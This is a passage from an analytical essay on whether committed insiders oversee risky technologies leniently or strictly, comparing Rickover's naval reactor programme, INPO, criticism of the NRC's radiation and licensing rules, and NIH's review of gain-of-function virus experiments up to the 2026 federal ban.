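Rickover ran the naval reactor programme for more than 33 years, until he retired in 1982. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*, a single organisation under him did both the AEC's and the Navy's share of the work, and he gained far-reaching control over the naval personnel involved. He personally both promoted reactors and judged them, the combination of roles that critics objected to in the AEC.

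Rickover used his power largely to refuse things. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), he told a House subcommittee two months after Three Mile Island that people had often pressed him to cut radiation shielding so that new ships could be smaller, and that he had not agreed. Removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would have made it 2% lighter and multiplied the crew's radiation exposure by ten. He had also turned down many proposals for smaller, lighter and cheaper reactors, because every one gave up safety margins for performance. He designed for the worst credible conditions, while others used averages. He built prototypes on land so that engineers could test a plant under sudden changes in power before a crew depended on it. The AEC had licensed large civilian reactors without any comparable test of their emergency cooling.

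Rickover also described the danger of commitment better than most critics of the AEC. He told the subcommittee that people who have spent years on a project feel possessive about it and keep hoping it will work out despite evidence to the contrary. He thought the person in charge had to set an example by stopping work and rebuilding equipment, whatever the cost. *Cores and Competencies*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site where many of the crews trained, describes him turning up with little or no notice to see conditions as they were. A guard there once stopped the Navy's most senior officer and, when asked, said he didn't recognize him but could tell he was not Rickover.

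By 1979 the programme had completed over 1,800 reactor-years of operation without an accident. The Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) reports a total of more than 7,600 reactor-years, still with no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed health or the environment. Since 1968 nobody in the programme has received a radiation dose of more than 5 rem in a year. The programme set that limit itself, and it became the federal limit only in 1994.

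This is the programme's own account, although the Environmental Protection Agency and several states have surveyed its sites and found no discernible effect on the environment. The clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If naval reactors had an accident once in every 5,000 reactor-years on average, the Navy would have had about a one in five chance of being accident-free so far. At one in every 2,500, the chance would have been 5%, so the true rate is probably lower than that. Naval reactors are also small and fairly simple, and they don't have to generate electricity at a profit.

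Rickover's circumstances also pushed him towards caution. A submarine's crew lives beside the reactor and cannot leave, whereas the AEC, according to the Idaho National Laboratory history, relied on remote sites and engineered safeguards to limit the damage from an accident. Warships also need permission to enter foreign ports, and a single accident could have led countries to refuse it to the whole fleet. No utility was losing millions of dollars a month while waiting for Rickover's decisions. He had steady support from Congress, though by his own account much less from the Navy, and both the NRC and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the safety of his ships. His case shows that a believer with a dual role can be strict, but it doesn't show that his belief made him strict.

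Rickover insisted that dividing responsibility leaves nobody responsible, but the Navy has since achieved a good record by dividing it. In 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard after a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Within 54 days the Navy had set up a safety program for hulls and flooding that splits authority among three offices. The managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical office has approved, and a third office checks that everyone complies. No submarine certified under the program has been lost, so insiders evidently managed to be strict under this arrangement as well as under Rickover's.

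### The industry's own inspectors

In December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its president answers to a board made up mainly of the companies' chief executives, and the companies fund INPO according to how many reactors they own. Around 2010, it sent a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as the plant's own staff.

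INPO gives every site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Each November its president takes the chief executives into a private room and tells them every site's grade, and any executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. About 40% of sites get a 1 and only 10 to 15% get a 3 or 4. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s. The companies' mutual insurer sees the grades and charges owners of plants with poor grades higher premiums.

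INPO established its reputation at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job, and they kept coming back when the answers from the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy them. Their concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant shut. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs. The AEC never treated the industry this harshly before 1975.

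Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, attributes this severity to the companies' dependence on one another. The public and Congress don't distinguish much between utilities, so an accident at the worst plant could close the best one. Each company had treated its plants as its own affair before Three Mile Island, but the accident gave every chief executive a reason to worry about maintenance at the other companies' plants.

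Rees's explanation complicates the idea that belief in a technology makes an overseer lenient. In the earlier formula, an overseer refuses a design when the chance that it is unsafe exceeds R/(R + M), where R is the harm from refusing a safe design and M is the harm from approving an unsafe one. Suppose a neutral overseer puts R at 1 and M at 9, and so refuses any design with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. A believer who puts R at 2 and keeps M at 9 has a threshold of about 18%. But a believer who also expects one accident to finish the whole industry might put M at 38, which lowers the threshold to 5%. Commitment to a technology therefore makes an overseer more lenient when a project's failure would hurt only its owner, but stricter when it would hurt everyone in the field.

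American reactors went from producing just over 60% of their maximum output in the 1980s to more than 90% by 2000, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). The report was written for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a non-profit that wants more reactors and cautious reform of the NRC. But the NRC was also tightening its oversight in those years, and nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Careful maintenance also keeps a plant running, so being strict about it probably paid for itself. INPO judges plants that already exist, and it has never had to tell a member to abandon a new design.

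INPO keeps its grades from the public, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, the group that fought the AEC over emergency cooling, has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. INPO was inspecting every American site when acid ate through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. Companies that suffer for each other's accidents can protect themselves by preventing accidents or by keeping bad news private. The AEC kept bad news private to protect the industry when it withheld the Idaho test results in 1971. INPO does tell the NRC about serious problems at particular plants, which makes concealment harder.

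### The charge that the NRC over-regulated

Jack Devanney, who writes in favour of cheap nuclear power, thinks Congress made its great mistake in 1974 when it split the AEC. In his view the AEC was right to weigh the benefits of electricity against the risks, and its plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest power ever and harmed no member of the public. He calls a regulator that considers only safety and has the final say "guaranteed stagnation". France's safety office was part of the Ministry of Industry in the 1970s, while the state power company more or less set its own standards and the country replaced most of its fossil-fuelled electricity. Japan, whose regulator was also part of a ministry, built some 60 reactors in an average of less than four years each.

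Japan is a bad example for Devanney, because the arrangement he says the Japanese "had right the first time" is the one that parliament's inquiry blamed for Fukushima. Japan then shut its plants. Devanney himself writes that too little weight on safety can lead a country to reject the technology and lose its benefits, which is much of what happened there. France supports him better, though a regulator can have a clean record through luck.

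In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump similarly accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and of "ignoring the reality that substitute forms of energy production also carry risk" (quoted in Longstreth and colleagues). The point about substitutes is a good one. If refusing a reactor means building another coal plant, the harm from refusing includes the coal plant's pollution, and a regulator who leaves it out will set R too low. Devanney once asked a group of Indonesian regulators to compare the hazards of coal and nuclear power, and one of them replied that coal was not his concern.

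Stein, at the Breakthrough Institute, makes a more procedural complaint. From 2019 the commissioners took an average of 270 days to vote on matters that should take 18 to 60 under their own procedures, and they finished only 20% on time. A single commissioner can sometimes block a decision by not voting, which he says is becoming more common. But slowness isn't the same as severity, because delay can hold up new safety requirements as well as new reactors. In two of his examples, a rule on emergency planning for advanced reactors waited more than 18 months for a vote while outside groups pressed for it, and the commissioners ignored a 2017 proposal for new cyber-security requirements for years before withdrawing it in 2025.

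### The two radiation rules

Critics who call the NRC too strict often point to two rules about radiation. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) estimates the cancer risk from small doses by drawing a straight line down to zero from the risk at large doses, where the evidence is reasonably good. Under LNT, half the dose carries half the risk, and no dose is entirely safe. The other rule, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), builds on LNT. A plant that already keeps its workers below the legal limit must cut their doses further wherever it reasonably can.

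LNT is hard to check at the doses that matter. Suppose that one rem adds one chance in 2,000 of cancer, and that 100,000 people each receive one rem. LNT then predicts 50 extra cancers. If 40,000 of these people would have developed cancer anyway, chance alone would typically move the total by about 155 in either direction, making the extra 50 too few to detect. The data would look much the same if there were a safe threshold above one rem.

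The value of ALARA depends heavily on whether LNT is true. Take a plant whose 1,000 workers each receive a tenth of a rem a year, the average that Rickover reported for his ships' operators in 1978. On the same assumption, LNT predicts one extra cancer every 20 years. If the owner spends $1 million a year to halve the doses, it prevents one cancer every 40 years, at a cost of $40 million. If small doses are harmless, it prevents none. How much the owner must spend depends on what the NRC and its inspectors consider "reasonably" achievable, and plant owners complain that the word has no fixed limit.

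In 2015 three scientists petitioned the NRC to drop LNT. The agency refused in 2021 but conceded that it was "generally impossible" to tell whether very low doses cause any disease. In 2025 scientists at the Idaho laboratory recommended raising the dose limit for workers and dropping the ALARA duty below it, and in January 2026 the Energy Department removed LNT and ALARA from its own regulations. But Katy Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office under President Biden, wants the NRC to wait for more long-term studies. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, would keep ALARA for existing plants and drop it for new ones. Nearly all these people want more nuclear power, so enthusiasm for it does not predict a person's view of the rules.

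Rickover's 1979 testimony to Congress is evidence against blaming ALARA on timid officials. He said exposure should be "as low as I can reasonably obtain" and gave that as his reason for keeping the shielding. He was as committed to nuclear technology as anyone, and he had chosen the principle himself. Unlike civilian operators, however, he could decide what was reasonable without a long argument with an inspector. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep LNT but replace the open-ended ALARA duty with a graded approach to doses below the limit. If the cost came mainly from arguments about the word "reasonably", that change would remove more of it than abandoning LNT would.

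### Licensing time and cost

Critics cite the growing time it took to license and build plants. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first unit took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence (1970 to 1976), while the second took thirteen (1974 to 1987).

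The first rise happened under the AEC, which Devanney admires and other critics consider captive. Its licensing and inspection caseload had grown sixfold while its staff had grown by half, so each employee had four times as much to do. Contested hearings with a major outside challenger rose from one in 1966 to nine in 1970. A court then ruled that the agency had to study the environmental effects of every licence, which added about two years. All of this could have slowed reviews without reviewers being any stricter about safety.

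Beaver Valley is a better comparison, because both units stand on the same site. But the Three Mile Island accident happened nearly five years after the second unit got its construction permit, and the NRC then issued no operating licences until February 1980. Growth in electricity demand slowed in those years, and labour and finance became more expensive. Orders for new reactors had already slowed before the accident. By 2010, utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. Most of these plans collapsed when shale gas made electricity cheap and Fukushima revived public fears, before anyone could find out how fast the NRC would have handled them.

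Other evidence shows costs but doesn't show that fear caused them. When Georgia's Vogtle plant added two reactors, the owner made 180 small design changes during construction, and each had to go through the NRC's process for amending a licence. That process was part of a reform meant to help builders by settling every question before construction began. Since 1990 Congress has also required the NRC to collect most of its budget in fees. The 2025 rate for advanced reactors was $148 per hour of staff time, less than half the normal rate, so an ordinary applicant pays more than $296 for every extra hour a reviewer spends on a doubt.

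In 1994 several utilities paid the consulting firm Towers Perrin to study the NRC. The study found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and that 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for not complying. The utilities had an interest in that result, and employees who have argued with an inspector aren't neutral. A year later the NRC's inspector general supported part of the study's findings when he found that inspectors had no clear idea how to concentrate on the problems that mattered most for safety.

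None of these figures shows that the NRC rejected, or made too expensive, plants that the evidence showed to be safe enough. The strongest recent evidence that it was too strict is its technical review of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor, which it finished in 18 months, nine months early and 11% under budget. Perhaps the agency could always have worked that fast, but this review may also have been less thorough, and nobody will know for some years.

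### Blame for accidents but not for missing plants

Critics usually explain over-regulation by the regulator's incentives. After a meltdown, Congress holds hearings and the NRC chairman may lose the job, but hardly anyone notices when a company gives up on a good design after years of questions. If an accident damaged a regulator's reputation 50 times as much as a needless refusal, an official who cared only about reputation would refuse anything with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous, even if the public would accept 10%. The NRC rarely has to refuse outright, since it can ask for more analysis until the applicant runs out of money.

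The argument does not depend on what officials believe, since a former reactor designer and a former campaigner against reactors would face the same hearings. Insiders might even be better at resisting the pressure to be strict, because their friends include people whose designs were abandoned. If so, putting more outsiders in charge would make the NRC stricter.

But politicians and companies have often blamed the NRC for strictness. Senator Domenici threatened in 1998 to cut its budget by a third, although its chair said the agency was already making the change he wanted. The industry commissioned the Towers Perrin study to complain. These critics mostly spoke for companies that already owned plants, which had managers, employees and senators to defend them. Until recently, hardly anybody lobbied for reactors that had not been built. So the blame argument predicts an agency that is strict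 with new designs and fairly lenient with operating plants whose owners are losing money.

Stein mentions that the NRC adopted a policy of treating some very small risks as "below regulatory concern", and that Congress forced it to revoke the policy. In that case the insiders tried to relax a rule, and the pressure to be strict came from outside politicians.

### How one agency can look captured and obstructive

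Longstreth and colleagues write that by the late 1990s the NRC appeared to Congress "both captured and capricious". These criticisms were partly about different decisions. The evidence of leniency is strongest for plants that owners had finished or were already running, such as Seabrook and Davis-Besse, where delay would have immediately cost somebody money. The evidence of obstruction comes largely from new designs and from paperwork.

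The agency's attitude changed over time, from the AEC's optimism to the eightfold rise in fines between 1978 and 1987. But that change cannot fully explain the conflicting evidence of leniency and strictness, because in 1997 alone the NRC's inspector general faulted the agency for enforcing minor rules too strictly and Congress's auditors faulted it for tolerating decline at badly run plants.

Critics also judge the same decision differently. Kendall called the AEC's 1973 changes to the emergency cooling criteria largely cosmetic, yet Longstreth and colleagues say the new rules closed one plant and forced others into slow redesigns. Fermi 1, the Detroit breeder reactor that the AEC approved over its advisers' doubts, later suffered a cooling fault that melted 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies and released no radiation. Opponents thought the advisers had been right, while the reactor's defenders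 thought its layers of protection had worked.

An overseer who cannot tell serious faults from trivial ones will also be too strict and too lenient at the same time, which is how the inspector general described the NRC's inspectors in 1995. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) suggests one reason. It credits the NRC with restoring a healthy attitude to safety at several troubled plants, but says the agency's managers dismissed signs that their own staff did not feel free to raise problems. An agency like that loses information about serious faults while its inspectors go on recording small ones.

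In 2000 the NRC replaced its system for assessing plants with one that grades each problem by its importance for safety. Both the industry and the former director of the Union of Concerned Scientists' nuclear safety project praised it. He would probably have objected if the NRC had simply become more lenient, so the new system must have helped it tell serious faults from minor ones. The system was already in use when the agency's staff prepared an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor and then relented, largely because of the cost to the owner. The staff had judged the danger serious enough to act on, so a better ranking would not have helped.

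## The case that virologists reviewed risky virus experiments too gently

The US government controls the riskiest virus experiments mainly by choosing which to fund, rather than by licensing them as the NRC licenses reactors. It has relied on life scientists, many of them employed by the funding agency, to judge which experiments are too dangerous. Critics say that these reviewers approved work that people outside the field would have stopped. Officials kept much of the record secret, but what has come out shows that some reviewers approved the research partly because they feared pandemics.

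### The moratorium of 1974

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Nobody had fallen ill and no official had told them to stop, yet laboratories around the world generally complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safeguards for experiments judged riskier, and that a few kinds of experiment should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned this advice into guidelines in 1976.

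Scientists who stop their own work before it has hurt anyone can hardly be called lenient, but Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, so the meeting dealt mostly with containment, the question on which biologists could claim the most authority. The restraint also required fairly little sacrifice, because no laboratory loses its lead in a seven-month pause that everyone observes.

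In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at local universities and appointed a board of residents, none of whom did such research, to review it. After months of hearings, the board recommended that the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. The residents relied on scientists for their facts, but they heard from opponents of the research as well as supporters and still came close to the verdict reached at Asilomar. So the scientists' decision to resume was probably not very lenient by the evidence of the time, whatever one thinks of how they made it.

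NIH did not propose replacing the guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

### The bird-flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams with NIH funding, under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble human airways. When the teams submitted their papers to journals, the US government asked its biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, whether publication could help someone make a weapon. The experiments were already over, so the board was not deciding whether they were worth the risk of an accident.

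Most of the board's members were life scientists, but many were not virologists. They included a retired judge, a former FBI official and a specialist in plant diseases. In December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous advice that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had never recommended this before. The next month Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year.

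The board met again at the end of March 2012. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan virologist on the board, described the meeting to the science magazine Undark. According to its article *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, members read one of the drafts in a conference room in Maryland because a foreign government had judged it too risky to post or email. Officials had given up on publishing only part of the work, so the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It voted 18 to 0 to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier's new draft made clearer that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it.

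Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board who had warned for years about a flu pandemic, protested to NIH in a letter that soon leaked. He wrote that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the outcome they got, and that the board had heard a one-sided account from people with an interest in continuing such research. Undark's reporting supports part of this. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute within NIH had funded the research, both argued for publication at the meeting. Imperiale found the public health argument compelling, but he was drained afterwards and sat alone in an empty part of the airport, wondering what would happen if something went wrong.

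The members' faith in virology does not easily explain the reversal, because they had the same faith a few months earlier, when they unanimously advised withholding the details. Since then, the papers had become clearer, the board's options had narrowed, and the members had heard from the officials who funded the work. The first two are respectable reasons to change one's mind, but the third reflects the board's dependence on NIH to organise its meetings and supply its information. If Osterholm was right about the speakers, the members could have fairly weighed the evidence they were given and still approved more than the full evidence warranted.

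### The pause of 2014

Pressure for a stricter policy grew after a series of accidents. In June 2014 dozens of employees at a federal laboratory may have come into contact with anthrax, and on 1 July staff found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom at NIH. Officials then disclosed that another laboratory had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. During this period, NIH dismissed the longest-serving members of the NSABB by email, including the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall.

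That July, Casadevall joined about 20 people, mostly academics, at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had helped to organise. Some wanted a moratorium on gain-of-function experiments. Others thought that went too far, and the group settled on a statement calling for a rigorous comparison of risks and benefits before any more experiments went ahead. Hundreds of scientists signed it, and hundreds signed a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards. On a virology podcast, the Columbia microbiologist Dickson Despommier wondered whether the critics were "McCarthy-like" in their view of science.

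In October the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that researchers could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The White House did this after the accidents, and the field's own reviewers had not asked for it. But many life scientists wanted something like it, so insiders disagreed about the pause. NIH had its own staff decide which projects the pause covered.

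### How NIH staff reviewed the Wuhan experiments

The best evidence of how the reviewers did their job comes from emails that U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning group that opposes the research, obtained by suing NIH under the Freedom of Information Act. Its article, *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, describes the replies as "rubber-stamping". The group chose which passages to quote, but it quotes enough of them for readers to follow the decision step by step.

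The grant belonged to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that was studying the risk of bat coronaviruses spreading to people. In May 2016 EcoHealth reported, a month late, that its partners at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had made two hybrids of SARS-like bat viruses in September 2015. EcoHealth now wanted to test how well the hybrids infected cells and mice, and to make similar ones based on MERS. Two NIH employees who managed the grant, Erik Stemmy and Jenny Greer, asked whether the pause covered this work.

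EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied on 8 June that the viruses were SARS-like, not SARS, and that nobody had ever shown the main one to infect people. He cited a study suggesting that the hybrids would be no more harmful than the originals. He also cited a paper from three months earlier but did not mention its conclusion that this group of viruses could infect people directly. His letter named a committee in North Carolina as the safety overseer. When Stemmy asked about this, Daszak called it a clerical error and said the Wuhan institute's own committee would oversee safety.

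On 30 June Stemmy put the question to more than a dozen colleagues. Several ran branches or divisions of Fauci's institute, which had awarded the grant, and at least one of the colleagues specialised in bacteria and fungi. Five days later, after a reminder, Linda Lambert, who headed the respiratory diseases branch, wrote that the SARS-like work was "technically not covered by the pause". She thought the MERS work had more potential to be gain-of-function research, but said Daszak had promised to stop if anything went wrong. Three colleagues agreed in a line or two. On 7 July NIH told EcoHealth that it could proceed, but the researchers had to stop and report at once if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus.

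Irene Glowinski, a deputy division director, had said she concurred but was still uneasy. The day before the letter went out, she had asked whether any of the money was going to China, and Stemmy told her that most of it was. Afterwards she asked whether NIH had to approve the Wuhan laboratory's safety level. Stemmy replied that the institute was "a major virology center" that collaborated with the World Health Organization. Dennis Dixon, the specialist in bacteria and fungi, thought they might need to consult the programme that controls the most dangerous germs, because one hybrid contained a gene from SARS. He then concluded that a single gene "should be OK" if it was not the sole cause of disease, and nobody consulted the programme.

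The forecast was wrong. In its fifth-year report, EcoHealth disclosed that one hybrid had infected mice far more effectively than the original virus, at times exceeding the limit NIH had set. In 2024 the health department suspended the grant, partly because EcoHealth had failed to stop the experiment and report the result immediately, and it later barred EcoHealth and Daszak from receiving federal funds. The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved, but the viruses in these experiments were too different from the one that caused it to have been its source.

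A wrong forecast doesn't prove leniency. Daszak and Fauci both told Congress that the experiments had not met the definition in the pause. The pause named SARS viruses, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that included SARS-like viruses from bats. In 2023 the government added some hybrids of this kind to its list of the most dangerous germs, which suggests that the older rule had not clearly covered them.

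But the reviewers also took the applicant's word on questions they could have checked. The paper that Daszak described incompletely had already been published. One email to the controlled-germs programme would have answered Dixon's question. NIH approved the work before Glowinski had finished asking about it, and left Daszak to enforce the safety condition at laboratories on another continent. The review was lenient in these respects, even if a thorough one might have reached the same decision.

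Critics disagree about why. Steve Massey, a bioinformatician at the University of Puerto Rico, thinks the reviewers lacked the scientific background to challenge Daszak's claims. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers molecular biologist who campaigns against such research, calls Lambert's reading of the pause a "deliberate misrepresentation". The quoted emails better fit a third explanation, that the reviewers relied on reputation and trust. Stemmy answered a question about safety by citing the Wuhan institute's reputation, which is an example of Kwak's status channel, and Lambert trusted Daszak to stop. The reviewers also belonged to the institute that had chosen the project, so they may have been reluctant to find fault with it. One case cannot separate these influences, and experiments on peer reviewers are better suited to doing so.

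### A panel that saw few projects

In December 2017 the government ended the pause and adopted the P3CO framework. The health department did not name the officials on the framework's review panel, so people outside government could not tell whether they were virologists, whether they knew the applicants or whether any had done this kind of research. The first projects the panel approved included bird-flu work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, which the public learned only in February 2019, when *Science* reported it.

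The panel could review only projects that NIH, the funding agency, sent it. NIH staff first had to decide that a project could reasonably be expected to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The framework exempted vaccine work and the monitoring of natural outbreaks. By early 2023, after five years, the panel had reviewed three projects, so it could have refused three at most, however strict its members were.

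A low number of reviews isn't necessarily a sign of leniency. Imperiale told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do the riskiest gain-of-function work, only a handful of them in the United States. But in January 2023, an audit by the health department's inspector general found that NIH had not referred EcoHealth's research to the panel, even though it had seen potential risks in the work and attached special conditions to it. NIH staff had concluded that the research did not fit the definition, and the auditors took no position on whether NIH had interpreted the framework correctly. They also found that EcoHealth had submitted its fifth-year report almost two years late and that NIH had not followed up in time.

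Congress's auditors at the GAO, who had criticised the NRC over Davis-Besse, looked at the process the same month. They recommended that the department standardise its terms, so that staff would identify the same projects as risky, and that it tell the public about the reviewers' expertise and how they applied the criteria. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), it had not carried out either recommendation by December 2025, although federal departments had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations on pathogen research that the auditors had made over the previous decade. The department could evidently respond to criticism, but it was slow to let outsiders judge its reviewers.

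Some insiders wanted stricter rules. In early 2023 the NSABB, the field's main advisory board and still mostly made up of scientists, recommended widening the definition to include less deadly pathogens and dropping the blanket exemptions for vaccines and monitoring. This suggests that life scientists don't always go easy on their own field.

At least one applicant found the panel severe. A scientist who spoke to Undark anonymously applied in 2022 to study why certain mutations had helped the COVID-19 virus spread, using a weakened version of the virus. NIH overruled the team's claim that the project did not need special review. The team spent hundreds of hours on documents without a template, and in July 2024 the panel turned the project down, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Delay can therefore block a project even if reviewers never find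 it dangerous. Imperiale would not say whether the work crossed the line without knowing more, but he thought the review had taken far too long.

### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the Biden administration replaced the P3CO framework with a policy that, according to NIH, covered many more germs and gave researchers, universities and funders new duties. COGR, an association of research universities, objected to the extra burden. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

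On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order on what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. Two days later, in its *Implementation Update*, NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy and stopped accepting new applications for such research. In June it ended support for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, formally replaced the 2024 policy and the P3CO framework. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment, if the result could seriously damage society. Projects that only might have such an outcome go to a single new review body, which advises the funding agency on whether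 they fall under the ban.

This body must include experts in security, law enforcement and ethics as well as microbiologists, and it must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, which addresses two old complaints. Insiders still make the first judgment. Researchers decide whether their own proposals might be dangerous, and a committee at their institution, which must include at least five life-science experts, helps to weigh the risks. A project has the "potential" to be dangerous if scientists with relevant expertise would expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". The new body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declare harmless. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funds for up to five years.

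The review process may take some time to start. The policy sets a 120-day deadline for agencies' guidance in one passage and a 180-day deadline in another. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), every flagged project stays on hold until the agency has written its own rules. In late November 2026, after the shorter deadline had passed, Harvard Medical School was still telling researchers to watch for that guidance in *Immediate*, its running list of regulatory changes. So the ban is in force before there is a working procedure for clearing borderline projects.

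Some scientists who had wanted tougher rules were also unhappy, because they feared that the vague wording would confuse researchers about what the government would fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest by a society of environmental journalists. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of such research, was pleased. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka, which the P3CO panel had approved again in its first years. The ban shows how far the politicians' idea of acceptable risk had moved from the reviewers', but it doesn't prove that the panel was lenient, because the White House acted under heavy political pressure after the pandemic.

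### The virologists' defence

Defenders of the research argue that it helps prevent pandemics. Kawaoka says his bird-flu experiments showed governments the need to stockpile vaccines. Knowing which mutations let H5N1 spread through the air could also help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, which matters more now that the virus has reached American dairy cattle. From 2024 to December 2025, 41 confirmed human cases were linked to dairy herds.

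The evidence for these benefits is mixed. GAO interviewed eight experts, and seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. Lipsitch gives an example of how the research can mislead. Virologists once put a drug-resistance mutation into a common flu strain and found that it crippled the virus. A few years later a fast-spreading strain carried the same mutation, because other changes in the virus had made the mutation an advantage.

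The complaint about unclear definitions is stronger, because vague rules also led to needless severity. In 2014 officials paused a number of flu projects, including some they later judged low-risk. In 2017 Seema Lakdawala, then at the University of Pittsburgh, received a shipment of weakened bird-flu viruses. By her account, the university's safety officers decided the viruses were on the list of the most dangerous germs and brought police to confiscate them. The FBI called, she hired a lawyer, and the university eventually acknowledged that the viruses were not dangerous. The university says it followed the proper procedures. The safety officers had little to gain from the research and a lot to lose if something escaped, which probably affected their judgment more than any view they had of virology.

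Virologists also say that critics exaggerate the risk of an accident. In 2014 Lipsitch and a colleague estimated the risk from how often laboratory workers catch the germs they handle, about two infections for every 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about an 18% chance of at least one infection, which could start an outbreak. Fouchier and others replied that the data came from laboratories with fewer safeguards than theirs, and Fouchier put the risk many orders of magnitude lower. GAO found no incident that had definitively resulted from such research.

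That clean record does not settle the dispute. If a dozen laboratories had done this work for 12 years at Lipsitch's rate of infection, the chance of no infections would still be about 75%. A clean record is therefore the most likely result whether Fouchier or Lipsitch is right.

Anice Lowen, a virologist at Emory University, and others point out that virologists would often be the first to suffer from an accident. Rickover's submarine crews had the same incentive to be careful. The incentive is weaker in virology because an infected laboratory worker, unlike a sailor hurt in a reactor accident, can infect people who never agreed to the risk.

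### Fear of pandemics as a reason to approve

A fear of meltdowns usually makes a nuclear regulator stricter, because refusing a reactor means giving up electricity, not safety. Refusing a virus experiment may make people less safe if the experiment would have helped the world prepare for a pandemic. In that case, a reviewer who dreads pandemics has a reason to approve it.

In the earlier example, a neutral overseer put the harm from a needless refusal (R) at 1 and the harm from a wrong approval (M) at 9, so the threshold for refusal, R/(R + M), was 10%. Suppose one virus reviewer starts from the same figures and another thinks pandemics are three times as bad. If the only purpose of the research is to prevent pandemics, the second reviewer should triple both figures, to R = 3 and M = 27. The threshold is still 10%, so the second reviewer's greater fear of pandemics doesn't change the decision.

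Fear of pandemics need not make a reviewer stricter about an experiment that could either cause or help prevent one. Let a be the chance that the experiment starts a pandemic, b the amount by which its results lower the chance of a natural one, and H the harm that a pandemic would do. The experiment is worth approving if bH is greater than aH, and H cancels out. A reviewer who thinks that the experiment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic and lowers the natural risk by 2 in 100,000 should approve it, and greater fear of pandemics only makes approval seem more urgent. If the true value of b is 1 in a million, the same reviewer, however frightened, has approved an experiment that makes a pandemic more likely.

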